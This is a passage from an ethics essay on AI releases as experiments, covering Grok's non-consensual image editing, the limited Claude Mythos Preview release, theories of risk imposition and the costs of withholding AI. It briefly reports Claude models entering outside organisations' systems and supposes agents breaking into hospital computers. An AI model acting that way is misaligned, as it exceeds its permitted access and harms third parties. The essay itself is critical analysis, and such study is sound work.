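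Detection was hardly a problem here, unlike with fraud, because Grok's account posted the images in public. The harm grew because the company was slow to act. On the New York Times estimate, each day of delay meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women. It is harder to say how well X monitored the feature. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Outsiders had much less information than X. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that on December 31 the detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it could observe. The Center's later estimate, which used a broader definition and a larger body of images, averaged 190 a minute. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch also complains that X blocked its research into sexualised images (Marsh, in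 *Sexualized images on X*).

The evidence is fairly clear about who bore the harm. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Over half of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. Meanwhile, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. X was also slow to remove them. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still available on January 15, and that some pictures could still be opened through a direct link after X had removed the posts.

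The release meets the condition on expected benefits, which is a weak one. Van de Poel deliberately does not require the benefits to outweigh the harm, so a useful photo editor meets it even if people also use it for mass abuse. The company could have offered nearly all the useful editing without the undressing, but that matters for the condition on containment, not the one on benefits.

A framework that replaces individual consent also does not fit Grok well, because approval by a public body is a poor substitute for consent when a company can ask the people affected. The usual obstacle to asking is that nobody can identify the victims beforehand, but here the user gave Grok a photograph of the victim. X could have let Grok edit a photograph only with the permission of the account that posted it. This would have failed whenever a user uploaded a picture from elsewhere, but it would have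 given many people a real chance to refuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Grok would fail almost any ethical test, so applying the conditions to it cannot show whether they help with closer cases. Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview very differently in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes in software, and Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools.

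This largely meets the condition on containment, at least for customers, because a bank's security team is much less likely than an anonymous user to use the model to attack a hospital. But choosing customers carefully does not contain a company's own tests, and one of the incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems happened that same month.

Anthropic also started small. Van de Poel wants deliberate scaling both to reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to improve learning. The programme reduced that risk, but Anthropic could learn less from it about misuse, because people whose job is to defend software do not behave like criminals.

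The two releases look most alike on democratic approval. Anthropic decided who would get the model, and no law required it to ask a public body first. It had a good reason for choosing defenders, and third parties stood to benefit from the repairs. But a small clinic had no say in whether its software supplier was on the list. The comparison suggests that a careful company can do a lot about containment and scale by itself, but that being careful does not give it anyone's permission.

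### Whether a release must meet every condition

Emanuel and colleagues treat each of their requirements for clinical research as necessary and all of them together as sufficient. Van de Poel describes his conditions only as prima facie obligations, which bind unless a weightier moral reason overrides them. He says they are "not intended as a checklist" and expects people to revise them after trying them out. Grok's failure to meet eleven of them therefore doesn't by itself settle whether the release was acceptable.

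He does not rank the conditions or give a rule for trading one against another. He thinks a framework that answered every question without public debate would repeat the overconfidence he is trying to avoid. Leaving the conditions unranked allows sensible exceptions. Anthropic could argue that waiting for a legislature would have left security holes open for longer. That is at least the right kind of reason, because the delay would have hurt third parties. X could hardly argue that a delay in increasing engagement would have hurt them.

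But somebody has to decide whether a reason is weighty enough to set a condition aside. If the company decides, it can excuse itself from any condition, including democratic approval. That condition therefore seems different from the rest, because it determines who may decide when the others can be set aside. A company should not be able to override it on its own judgment, except perhaps for a short time in an emergency.

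Mollen argues that researchers cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw in real-world research "without severely altering the practice". Van de Poel gave up individual consent but kept the right to withdraw, so Mollen's argument applies to van de Poel's framework too.

Mollen is right about machine-written scams, which nobody can opt out of receiving. The Grok case is less clear, because a setting that let users block Grok from using their own photographs would have changed the practice without ending it. If a company can continue a practice only by denying people a way to opt out, that may be a reason to change it drastically.

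Governments can sometimes withdraw on people's behalf. National Technology News reports that Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The blocks made Grok harder to use in those countries, but they could not stop a user elsewhere from altering a photograph of a Malaysian woman.

Approval raises a more basic problem, because neither Britain nor the EU had a body whose job was to approve such a feature. Both had weaker rules, under which a company must assess risks but does not have to wait for anyone's agreement. Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The Commission is asking whether X sent it a report on the risks of Grok's functions before adding them. According to Vergnolle, X's three annual risk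 reports never mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

A legislature can more realistically rule on kinds of systems than on individual releases. The EU's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent did this for one use, and it took effect in December 2026, about eleven months after the surge. Vergnolle wonders whether new rules are the best way forward when regulators have not vigorously enforced existing ones. Her doubt is fair, but enforcement after release would not amount to the approval van de Poel has in mind.

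### What a developer could do alone

Most of the conditions that Grok failed are ones a developer can meet without anyone's permission. A developer can test a feature on consenting adults, release it to a few users first, watch what they do, and keep a way to switch the feature off. It can also say publicly whom a release might endanger, name the people responsible for stopping it, refuse to process pictures of children, and set money aside for victims. Where it can identify the people at risk, it can ask them or let them opt out.

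A developer can consult the public, but it cannot approve its own release on the public's behalf or decide impartially whether the expected benefits are real and whether the hazards fall on the right people. People also need a public authority to withdraw from a shared risk, because one company's restraint does not bind its competitors.

A developer can stop an experiment on its own but has reasons to delay. The days when X most needed to restrict Grok fell in the same month as its record engagement. An authority with the power to suspend a feature would not have had that reason to wait, but it would have needed to know what the feature did.

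## The reply that all technology spreads this way

No authority approved social networks or camera phones for their effects on society, although both affected people who never used them. A defender of AI companies can draw three arguments from this. The historical argument is that cars, smartphones and social media spread without anyone's consent, so it is unfair to single out AI. The moral argument is that everyone imposes small risks on strangers every day, and ordinary life would be impossible if they had to ask first. The psychological argument is that people dislike the word "experiment" more than the risk.

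### Technologies that need approval first

Not all technology spreads this way, because regulators must approve some products before the public can use them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, the aviation regulator must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the Environmental Protection Agency must register a new pesticide before farmers can buy it. A textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, imagines Steve Jobs launching a cancer drug in 2007 instead of the iPhone. People would have insisted on a decade of trials, and the chapter asks why they are so relaxed about information technology.

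Even the iPhone had to be cleared by the US communications regulator before it went on sale, which is partly why Jobs announced it almost six months ahead. But that regulator checks a phone's radio emissions, not distraction or the loss of privacy, the harms at issue in the textbook. Cars are also a mixed case, since the European Union approves each model before sale, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own.

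The table compares some technologies under US rules. The entries on harm and speed are rough.

| Technology | Approval before sale? | Severe harm | Can it be undone? | Speed of spread | Risk to non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes | Death | Often not | Years | Usually low |
| Airliners | Yes | Hundreds of deaths at once | No | Years | Low |
| Pesticides | Yes | Poisoning, chronic illness | Often not | A few seasons | High |
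| Cars | No, makers certify them | Death | No | Decades | High |
| Smartphones | Only for the radio | Lost privacy, distraction | Partly | About a decade | Moderate |
| Social media | No | Harassment, lost privacy | Partly | A few years | Moderate |
| General-purpose AI | No general legal requirement | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Months | High for some uses |

No single feature explains which technologies need approval. If approval depended on danger to non-users, cars would need it, because US drivers kill thousands of pedestrians a year, and most drugs would not. Severe and irreversible harm does not explain it either, because cars cause that too. But cars spread slowly, which gave legislators time to add driving tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance. AI developers give legislators much less time.

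Part of the explanation is that approval requirements tend to follow disasters. In 1938, Congress began requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, a year after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 Americans. Until then, drugs also spread without approval. The lack of a similar rule for AI may therefore mean only that legislators have not yet acted.

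Leaded petrol spread the way the historical argument describes, so it is as good a precedent as the smartphone, though a defender of AI companies would be unlikely to offer it as a model. It went on sale in 1923. Some of the workers who made the additive died the following year, and sales resumed after a short suspension. American drivers could still buy it for ordinary cars until 1996. By then its fumes had damaged the brains of children, including those whose families had no car.

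It also matters whether a test before sale could find the harm. A drug trial can reveal liver damage, and engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, but no laboratory test in 2006 could have shown what smartphones would do to family life. AI companies can fairly say the same about some long-term effects of their products, but not about a feature like Grok's image editor, whose main danger a quick test would have revealed. An approval process could examine the harms that tests can find, much as the communications regulator examined the iPhone's radio, and leave the others to monitoring.

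Pesticides are probably the closest precedent for AI's effects on third parties. Spray drifts onto neighbours, and residues reach people who eat the crop, but nobody asks each of them for consent. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to refuse a pesticide that poses an unreasonable risk to people or the environment, taking its economic and social benefits into account. A company can generally test an unregistered pesticide on up to ten acres without a federal permit, but needs one for larger trials. A similar rule for AI would let developers run small trials freely and require them to get permission before expanding. It would be harder to apply, though, because a general-purpose model has no list of uses for a regulator to assess, as a pesticide has on its label.

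Regulatory approval delays useful products and does not guarantee safety. US regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But once the danger was clear, regulators could ground every 737 MAX, even if Boeing disputed the evidence.

### Whether every risk needs permission

The moral argument is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the laws were better. Most people think they have a right not to be injured by others. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of injury would also violate that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that if any chance is enough, driving through a town violates the rights of everyone who lives there.

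Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis. As Binik (2017) summarises it in *Does benefit justify research with children?*, almost everything people do carries some small risk of serious harm to somebody, so they could do hardly anything if they never imposed risk without consent. Hayenhjelm and Wolff also object to the alternative of allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms. That rule is too permissive, because it lets small gains for many people outweigh a serious danger to a few. A chatbot that saves millions of users a few minutes each could pass this test even if it seriously harmed some people who never used it.

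A natural compromise is to require consent only for risks above some threshold. Premise 4 of the objection sets the threshold at minimal risk, above which it requires consent and review. Smith (2024) describes two problems with thresholds in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. To see one of them, suppose a man, for fun, picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. With six chambers, the chance of killing the stranger is 1 in 600,000. If the threshold is 1 in 500,000, he has not violated the stranger's right, yet no amount of fun could justify what he did.

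The other problem comes from the philosopher David McCarthy. A landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond shared with one neighbour, who then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river, where each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's right. But dumping in the river is far more dangerous overall, with about a 63% chance of harming at least one person if the risks are independent.

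If critics apply the minimal-risk test to each person separately, Premise 4 has the same weakness as SACHRP's limit for review boards, because a release to the whole world could need less permission than a trial in one town. The critics would do better to count total expected harm as well.

McCarthy gives up the threshold. He thinks every imposed risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. Smith replies with the example of a man making toast, who has perhaps a one in billions chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. Wanting toast is a trivial reason, and a right that can be infringed for it does not seem worth much. Smith's reply has less force against a company that releases an AI system, because the company's reasons are rarely so trivial. On McCarthy's view, the company may release the system only if those reasons outweigh the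 burden on the people it endangers.

Smith also argues that the man with the revolver would act wrongly even if he did not intend to endanger anyone. Suppose his toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he fires one of the 100,000 revolvers at the stranger. He only wants breakfast, but he is hardly less blameworthy than if he had meant to endanger the stranger. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot excuse a risk merely by saying that it never wanted its customers to commit fraud.

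Smith's own solution distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. A toaster that burns down a house has malfunctioned, whereas a loaded revolver that fires has worked as designed. A chatbot that writes a persuasive email for a fraudster has also worked as designed, so it seems more like the revolver. But shops are allowed to sell kitchen knives, which also work as designed when someone uses them in a stabbing.

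### What people get in return for the risk

A right against risk can avoid the problem of paralysis if it allows exceptions. In *Risk and Rights* (2012), Klaus Steigleder argues that a theory must respect the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people exposed to them. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for these exceptions, including compensation, a fair exchange of risks and reasonable precaution. Drivers meet these conditions fairly well, but AI developers meet them less well.

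Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) gives a reason to think that victims may be owed something even when nobody is to blame. In one example, a man comes home and flips a light switch. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this causes a flash of electricity next door that badly burns his neighbour. Thomson argues that he has infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed, although he is not at fault. She treats fault as relevant but not decisive in whether he must pay compensation. If she is right, a developer that could not have foreseen a harm may still owe something to the victim.

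Thomson also argues that a chain of causes can continue through somebody else's choice. On a very hot day, a man asks his neighbour, "Hot enough for you?", and the neighbour gets so angry that he shoots the mailman in the foot. According to Thomson, the remark was a cause of the injury. A developer can likewise be a cause of a fraud that its customer chose to commit. But few people would make the man who made the remark pay the mailman's medical bills, so a victim of the fraud needs to show more than causation to have a good claim against the developer.

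Endörfer, writing in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, sees compensation as a compromise, since prohibiting highly beneficial activities would sacrifice too much. Compensation would be easy to arrange for some AI harms. When a company's own agents break into an outside organisation's systems, the company can use its records to identify whom they harmed, and pay. It would be harder for a fraud victim, who would have to find out which system wrote the fraudulent message and perhaps show that a clumsier message would not have fooled her.

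Motor insurance partly solves the problem of the unknown culprit. British drivers must carry insurance, and an insurer-funded body can compensate people injured by untraced drivers. A levy on AI developers could pay for a similar fund. Since October 2024, British payment rules have also required banks to repay many people tricked by fraudsters into making a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. A pensioner can therefore get her savings back without knowing whether a chatbot was involved, but the banks cover the loss and the developer contributes nothing.

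Compensation also has limits. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is reparable in principle but exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. A large developer could refund the savings stolen from a thousand accounts, but it might not be able to repair the damage if its agents disabled software that thousands of hospitals use. Holm is more pessimistic in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finding significant practical problems with both thresholds and compensation.

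Hansson, who objected to loose uses of the word "experiment", proposes a fair exchange of risks. In his view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but this right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A driver, for example, endangers other people and in return accepts the risk from their driving. Someone who never drives gains less from this exchange but still benefits from ambulances and deliveries.

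The recipient of a scam email gets little in exchange for the risk, because she has no wish to use the matching freedom to send such emails herself. Hansson allows people to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so a defender could say that she gains from innovation as a whole, including antibiotics and electricity. But that would justify almost any new product, because the benefits of antibiotics are large enough to outweigh the harms of many bad ones. She can reasonably ask whether she would be better off with the antibiotics and without the scams, or with an AI system that had stronger safeguards.

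The remaining condition is reasonable precaution, which bioethicists have also proposed as a limit on risks to bystanders. Drivers may endanger pedestrians only if they have passed a test, keep to the speed limit and use a car with working brakes. The state sets and enforces these conditions. An AI developer mostly chooses its own precautions, so the protection third parties get depends on the company. Anthropic gave them substantial protection when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, while X gave them very little when Grok began altering photographs.

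Airbags are a better precedent for iterative deployment than driving is. Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers crash-tested them with dummies representing many kinds of people, including infants and pregnant women. Airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers then studied real accidents and made the injuries much rarer and less severe. Even thorough testing had missed problems that only use could reveal. But the engineers tested first, and an airbag mainly endangers the people in the car that has one.

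The problem of paralysis therefore defeats the demand that everyone consent to every risk. It gives a company little defense against a critic who asks for insurance, outside rules or a share of the benefits, because driving became acceptable partly through conditions like these.

### Whether people object to the risk or to the experiment

Calling a release an experiment may greatly affect how people react to it, even if, as Peterson thinks, it makes no ethical difference. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some read that he had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, others that he hung posters in every treatment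 room, and the rest that he ran an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

Participants rated the decision from 1, very inappropriate, to 5, very appropriate. The badges scored 3.93 on average and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74, even though every patient in it would have received one of the two policies that other participants approved of. The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the study, but it persisted, and healthcare workers showed it too.

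In four of the studies, the researchers sorted participants' explanations by type. Of those who rated an experiment, 24% objected to experimenting itself, saying for example that the director was "playing with lives" or treating people like "guinea pigs". Only one of the 791 people who rated a policy made that complaint. Another 18% of those rating an experiment objected that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those rating a policy. Yet the director had not tested the policies either, and none of the descriptions mentioned consent. Some participants also seemed to assume that experts already knew, or ought to know, what worked.

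Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation for most of the results. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, then 60% will object to an experiment that randomly serves one or the other, even if they have nothing against experiments. The results for self-driving cars fit this explanation, since 11.5% of participants objected to one policy and 19% to the other, slightly more in total than the 28% who objected to the experiment.

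When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, they estimated that people rated the experiment at 3.48 and their less preferred policy at 3.44, so the aversion had disappeared. It remained in the hospital scenario and in one about blood pressure drugs, but they thought the way the scenarios were described caused this. The director running the experiment knows of two ways to save lives and gives each patient only one of them, for no stated reason, so a participant could reasonably wonder why he doesn't use both.

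Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical criticism by having each participant rate both policies and the experiment. They still found people who approved of the policies but objected to comparing them. This addresses the dairy and peanuts problem, but not the complaint about how the scenarios described the experiments.

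In 2023 Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis questioned how widely the effect holds. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes their seven studies, all on medical topics. They repeated one of the original studies exactly and got the same result. In the other six they changed the wording, offered more ways to respond and recruited people from several Western countries. Those six studies found no general aversion to experiments.

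Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the exact copy had confirmed the effect, while the other six studies changed too many things at once to show which change made the difference. For instance, participants rated several hospitals on six measures rather than one doctor's decision on a single scale. Some of the measures did show aversion, and the long descriptions might have made participants less attentive. The effect seems real for some descriptions, but it is too sensitive to the details to support a claim about what the public thinks of experiments in general, let alone of AI releases.

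Organisations seem to find untested launches easier than trials. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce programmes on a large scale, even when their effects were uncertain, than to phase them in so that researchers could study them. Part of the reason was fear of public reaction, but politicians also wanted to show that they were acting.

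If a company responds to the "guinea pig" complaint by releasing its product to everyone without a trial, the public is no safer and learns less. Pearson, an education company, drew criticism for randomly assigning schools to use its software with or without encouraging messages. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so without the experiment the company might well have given everyone the worse version. Meyer and colleagues remark that, outside experiments, people often get one of two options that nobody has compared.

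A critic who condemns a careful trial of an AI system but accepts an overnight launch of the same system has the priorities backwards, because the trial exposes fewer people at first and gives the company a better chance of noticing harm. This makes it harder to object that a company is experimenting, and gives more reason to demand that it experiment properly, with a comparison group, a written protocol and a rule for stopping.

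The argument works only if both options are acceptable. Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose policies that participants considered appropriate, and the hospital director was trying to help the patients affected. A risky AI release may not be appropriate, and the company may not be trying to help the people it affects. Giving Grok's image editor to a random half of X's users would have produced better evidence about abuse, but the women in the photographs would have had the same objection. Dietvorst and colleagues think an unacceptable option also explains the anger at OkCupid, which had lied to its customers about how well they matched.

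Meyer and colleagues themselves accept that people can often reasonably insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy on them. A critic can therefore consistently object to both the trial and the untested launch. Mizrahi, Littlejohn and Bengio come close to this position, since their demand for proof of safety applies whether or not anyone calls the release an experiment.

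## The reply that withholding AI also has costs

Withholding an AI system can also hurt people. Suppose a system could recognise a woman's rare illness, but its developer is still testing it and her doctor misses the diagnosis. Nobody asked her whether she accepted the delay, just as nobody asks a pensioner whether she accepts the scams that follow a release. A defender of AI companies can therefore ask why only the pensioner would have a complaint.

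Defenders of iterative deployment claim that withholding AI has four drawbacks. People go without the benefits, the developer learns less about misuse, society has to adjust to a bigger change at once when the system is finally released, and less careful developers take over the market.

### Benefits lost

Some recent evidence of AI's benefits comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests, and announced the results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).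 On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

All of these cases were simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint on an earlier version of the system, describes how the hard cases worked. A program holds the patient's file and reveals only what the doctor or the AI system asks for. If they order a test the real patient never had, the program makes up a plausible result. The scores therefore show that the system is good at choosing questions and drawing conclusions from reliable answers, but not how well it copes with a patient who forgets a symptom, or whether its patients would live longer. The physicians were also generalists working alone, and in practice they might have sent such patients to a specialist.

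None of the hard cases involved a healthy patient, so the preprint could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Such errors could matter a great deal in everyday use. If one visitor in 1,000 has a certain disease and the system wrongly diagnoses it in 2% of the others, it will produce about 20 false alarms for every real case. In a separate study in Science, OpenAI's o1 model also outperformed physicians on real emergency department cases. Even so, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to use such models only as an aid until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

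Even if the results hold up in hospitals, they support a narrower release than a company might want. MAI-DxO works by prompting existing language models, so hospitals would need access to a strong model, but they could have it without scammers getting access too. A company can't justify selling a general-purpose chatbot to everyone by pointing to a benefit that it could deliver through hospitals. The case for public release is stronger for people who have no doctor to consult. The preprint suggests that such systems could be especially useful in remote and under-resourced places, and might eventually run on patients' own phones if developers can show that they are safe.

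The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much larger claim about lost benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching an AI far more capable than any human, which he thinks could cure diseases and reverse ageing, to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation may still die of the disease. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day without such an AI.

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if the launch succeeded. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

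These figures cover only people alive today. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers against fixating on the numbers, and he says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy. It doesn't show that delaying an ordinary chatbot causes 170,000 deaths a day. In his more detailed models, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, so he too would withhold a finished system for a while.

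The surgery comparison is a poor answer to the objection about consent because a heart patient decides about his own heart, while whoever launched a superintelligence would be operating on everybody, including people who had refused. One of them is Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician who, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Good odds don't permit a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient, so Bostrom's calculation wouldn't justify overriding Häggström's refusal even if it were right about his life expectancy.

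### Lessons lost

A developer that withholds a system can't learn from how strangers misuse it. This is a loss, since volunteers would hardly have produced the medical spam that surprised OpenAI early on. But some lessons no longer require a release. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method for replaying 1.3 million past conversations, with identities removed, through a new model to see how its behaviour differs. According to ngloverr, in *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation*, the models could hardly distinguish the test from real use, so they probably behaved much as they would with real users. The method reduces the loss, but it can't reveal requests that people will think of only once a model can do more.

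The value of the lessons also depends on what the company does with them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports releasing models for now, with proper precautions, but thinks iterative deployment works only if a company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". He also finds it strange to respond to serious uncertainty about a release's safety by going ahead, especially if the company could not undo the release. If no finding would lead a company to hold back its next model, losing the findings matters less than the company suggests.

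### A bigger jump later

In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. That view called for treating each system with more caution than its apparent power justified, and the company says this is why it held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to handle the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a company skipped several releases, people would face all the changes at once.

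Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in releasing GPT-2, rejected this account of the release. He wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. According to Nolan, Brundage was more worried that the statement set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" and the company otherwise keeps shipping. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

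Brundage praised most of OpenAI's statement, and his criticism fits the passage about GPT-2 better than the whole, since OpenAI says elsewhere in the statement that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But he is right that gradual progress does not determine who bears the burden of proof. Mizrahi would make the company prove that a system is safe, and he could do so whether progress was smooth or sudden. GPT-2's harmlessness doesn't settle the question either because, as Mowshowitz points out, nobody knew beforehand that the model would do so little damage, and a staged release was a way to find out.

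The assumption of gradual progress is also doubtful. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are minor. He added that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from what came before. Several of the company's past models, including GPT-4 and o1, seemed to Mowshowitz like sudden steps.

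Even if progress is gradual, the argument partly undermines the claim that delay deprives people of benefits. If each model is slightly better than the last, people who wait three months for the next one lose little, because they can keep using the one they have. They lose more by waiting for a much better model, but then experience with the old model is a poorer guide to the new one's dangers. A company therefore can't easily claim both that its steps are small enough to be safe and that delaying one of them would deprive people of a lot.

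Also, withholding makes the jump larger only if the company keeps developing new systems in the meantime. Bostrom describes a less obvious version of the problem, in which governments pause AI development but computers and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, AI advances explosively, and people have had no practice with weaker systems. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but a much weaker one to a delay of a few months, during which a company could publicly demonstrate what is coming. For example, a bank that hears a demonstration of a cloned voice can start preparing before any customer loses money to one.

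### Leaving the field to others

Bostrom also lists ways restraint could put worse people in control of AI. If governments pause AI development, it may continue elsewhere, go underground, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. A national security exemption could push it into the military, which is less open and more interested in destructive uses. Bostrom doesn't assign probabilities to these possibilities, and most of them concern a pause on development rather than a delay to one product.

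If a competitor would soon sell a similar product, a careful company prevents little harm by waiting, but the public also misses little, because people can use the competitor's version. Lost benefits and careless rivals therefore can't both be strong reasons against withholding the same product, unless the rival's version is much less useful or much more dangerous.

Releasing a product also affects what rivals do. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a starting gun that sharply increased spending on language models, and he notes that competitors can copy or reverse-engineer a model once it is released. If companies get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, each can cite the others as its reason for doing so. The argument about rivals is therefore stronger against one company holding back alone than against a rule that binds every company, though a national rule would not bind developers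 abroad.

### The victims nobody sees

In March 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules on what people could create with its tools when it released image generation in GPT-4o (Willison 2025, *27th March 2025*). Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that broad restrictions always feel safest, but that people rarely consider the harm done by inaction, such as the ideas and innovations that never appear because a company feared the worst case. She said some people call these losses "invisible graveyards", a phrase she found too morbid.

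Jang's point is fair, and a company that counted only the harms of a release would restrict too much. But many victims of a release are also invisible, such as people who never learn that a chatbot wrote the scam that fooled them, and if a company should count unseen benefits, it should count these harms too.

The image of the invisible graveyard comes from arguments about drug regulation. If the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and their families can sue. If it takes too long to approve a drug that would have saved people, those people die of their disease, and their families seldom know that the drug existed. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to wait too long. If a drug prevents one death a year for every 100 people who take it, and 50,000 people would take it, a six-month delay results in about 250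 deaths.

An AI company can't use this argument unchanged. The estimate of 250 lives depends on a trial that measured how well the drug works. Critics such as Mizrahi are asking for such a trial, and without one, nobody can say how many people a delay would hurt. A regulator is also blamed for harm but gets little credit for speed, so it tends to delay too long. A company that decides on its own releases earns money from speed and bears little of the harm to outsiders, so it will tend to release too early. The comparison is therefore more useful as a warning to a future AI regulator than as a defence of how the companies operate now.

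People harmed by delay can also draw attention to that harm. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the following years regulators loosened their rules for people with life-threatening illnesses. Those patients were asking to take risks with their own bodies, not to try drugs whose side effects would fall on strangers.

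### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The argument so far has assumed that a harm caused by a release is as bad as a harm that a delay fails to prevent. Many people think that causing harm is worse. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. He may drive past one person in danger, since the five would die if he stopped. But if someone is trapped on the road, he may not drive over that person to reach the five. One person dies and five live in both cases, but the driver kills someone only in the second.

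Others deny that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who plans to do the same, finds the child already drowning in the bath, and watches. The second man only lets the child die, but he seems just as wicked. The example shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing when the motives are equally bad, but it doesn't show that a developer who delays a useful product to test it has done something as bad as a developer who releases a dangerous one.

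Some harms from AI releases resemble the one in Foot's driver case more closely than others. A company whose own agents break into a hospital's computers is close to the position of the driver who runs somebody over. When a customer commits fraud with a chatbot, the customer does the harm and the company makes it easier, which seems less serious than doing the harm but more serious than failing to prevent it. So a company should probably give the frauds it enables somewhat more weight than the harms it fails to prevent, though no philosophical argument determines exactly how much more.

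The ethics of withholding also depend on who does it. A company that keeps its own product back fails to help, but a government that forbids a willing company to sell the product prevents patients from getting help, which is closer to causing harm. A regulator therefore can't dismiss the costs of delay as mere failures to help, and owes patients some evidence that the wait protects someone.

### When starting small is worth the delay

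In the earlier example of two release sizes, releasing the system at 100 million uses a day harms 1,060 people before the developer finishes its ten-day repair. Starting at 1 million uses a day harms 70 people, 990 fewer, but it delays full release by 70 days, during which the public gets 1% of the benefits.

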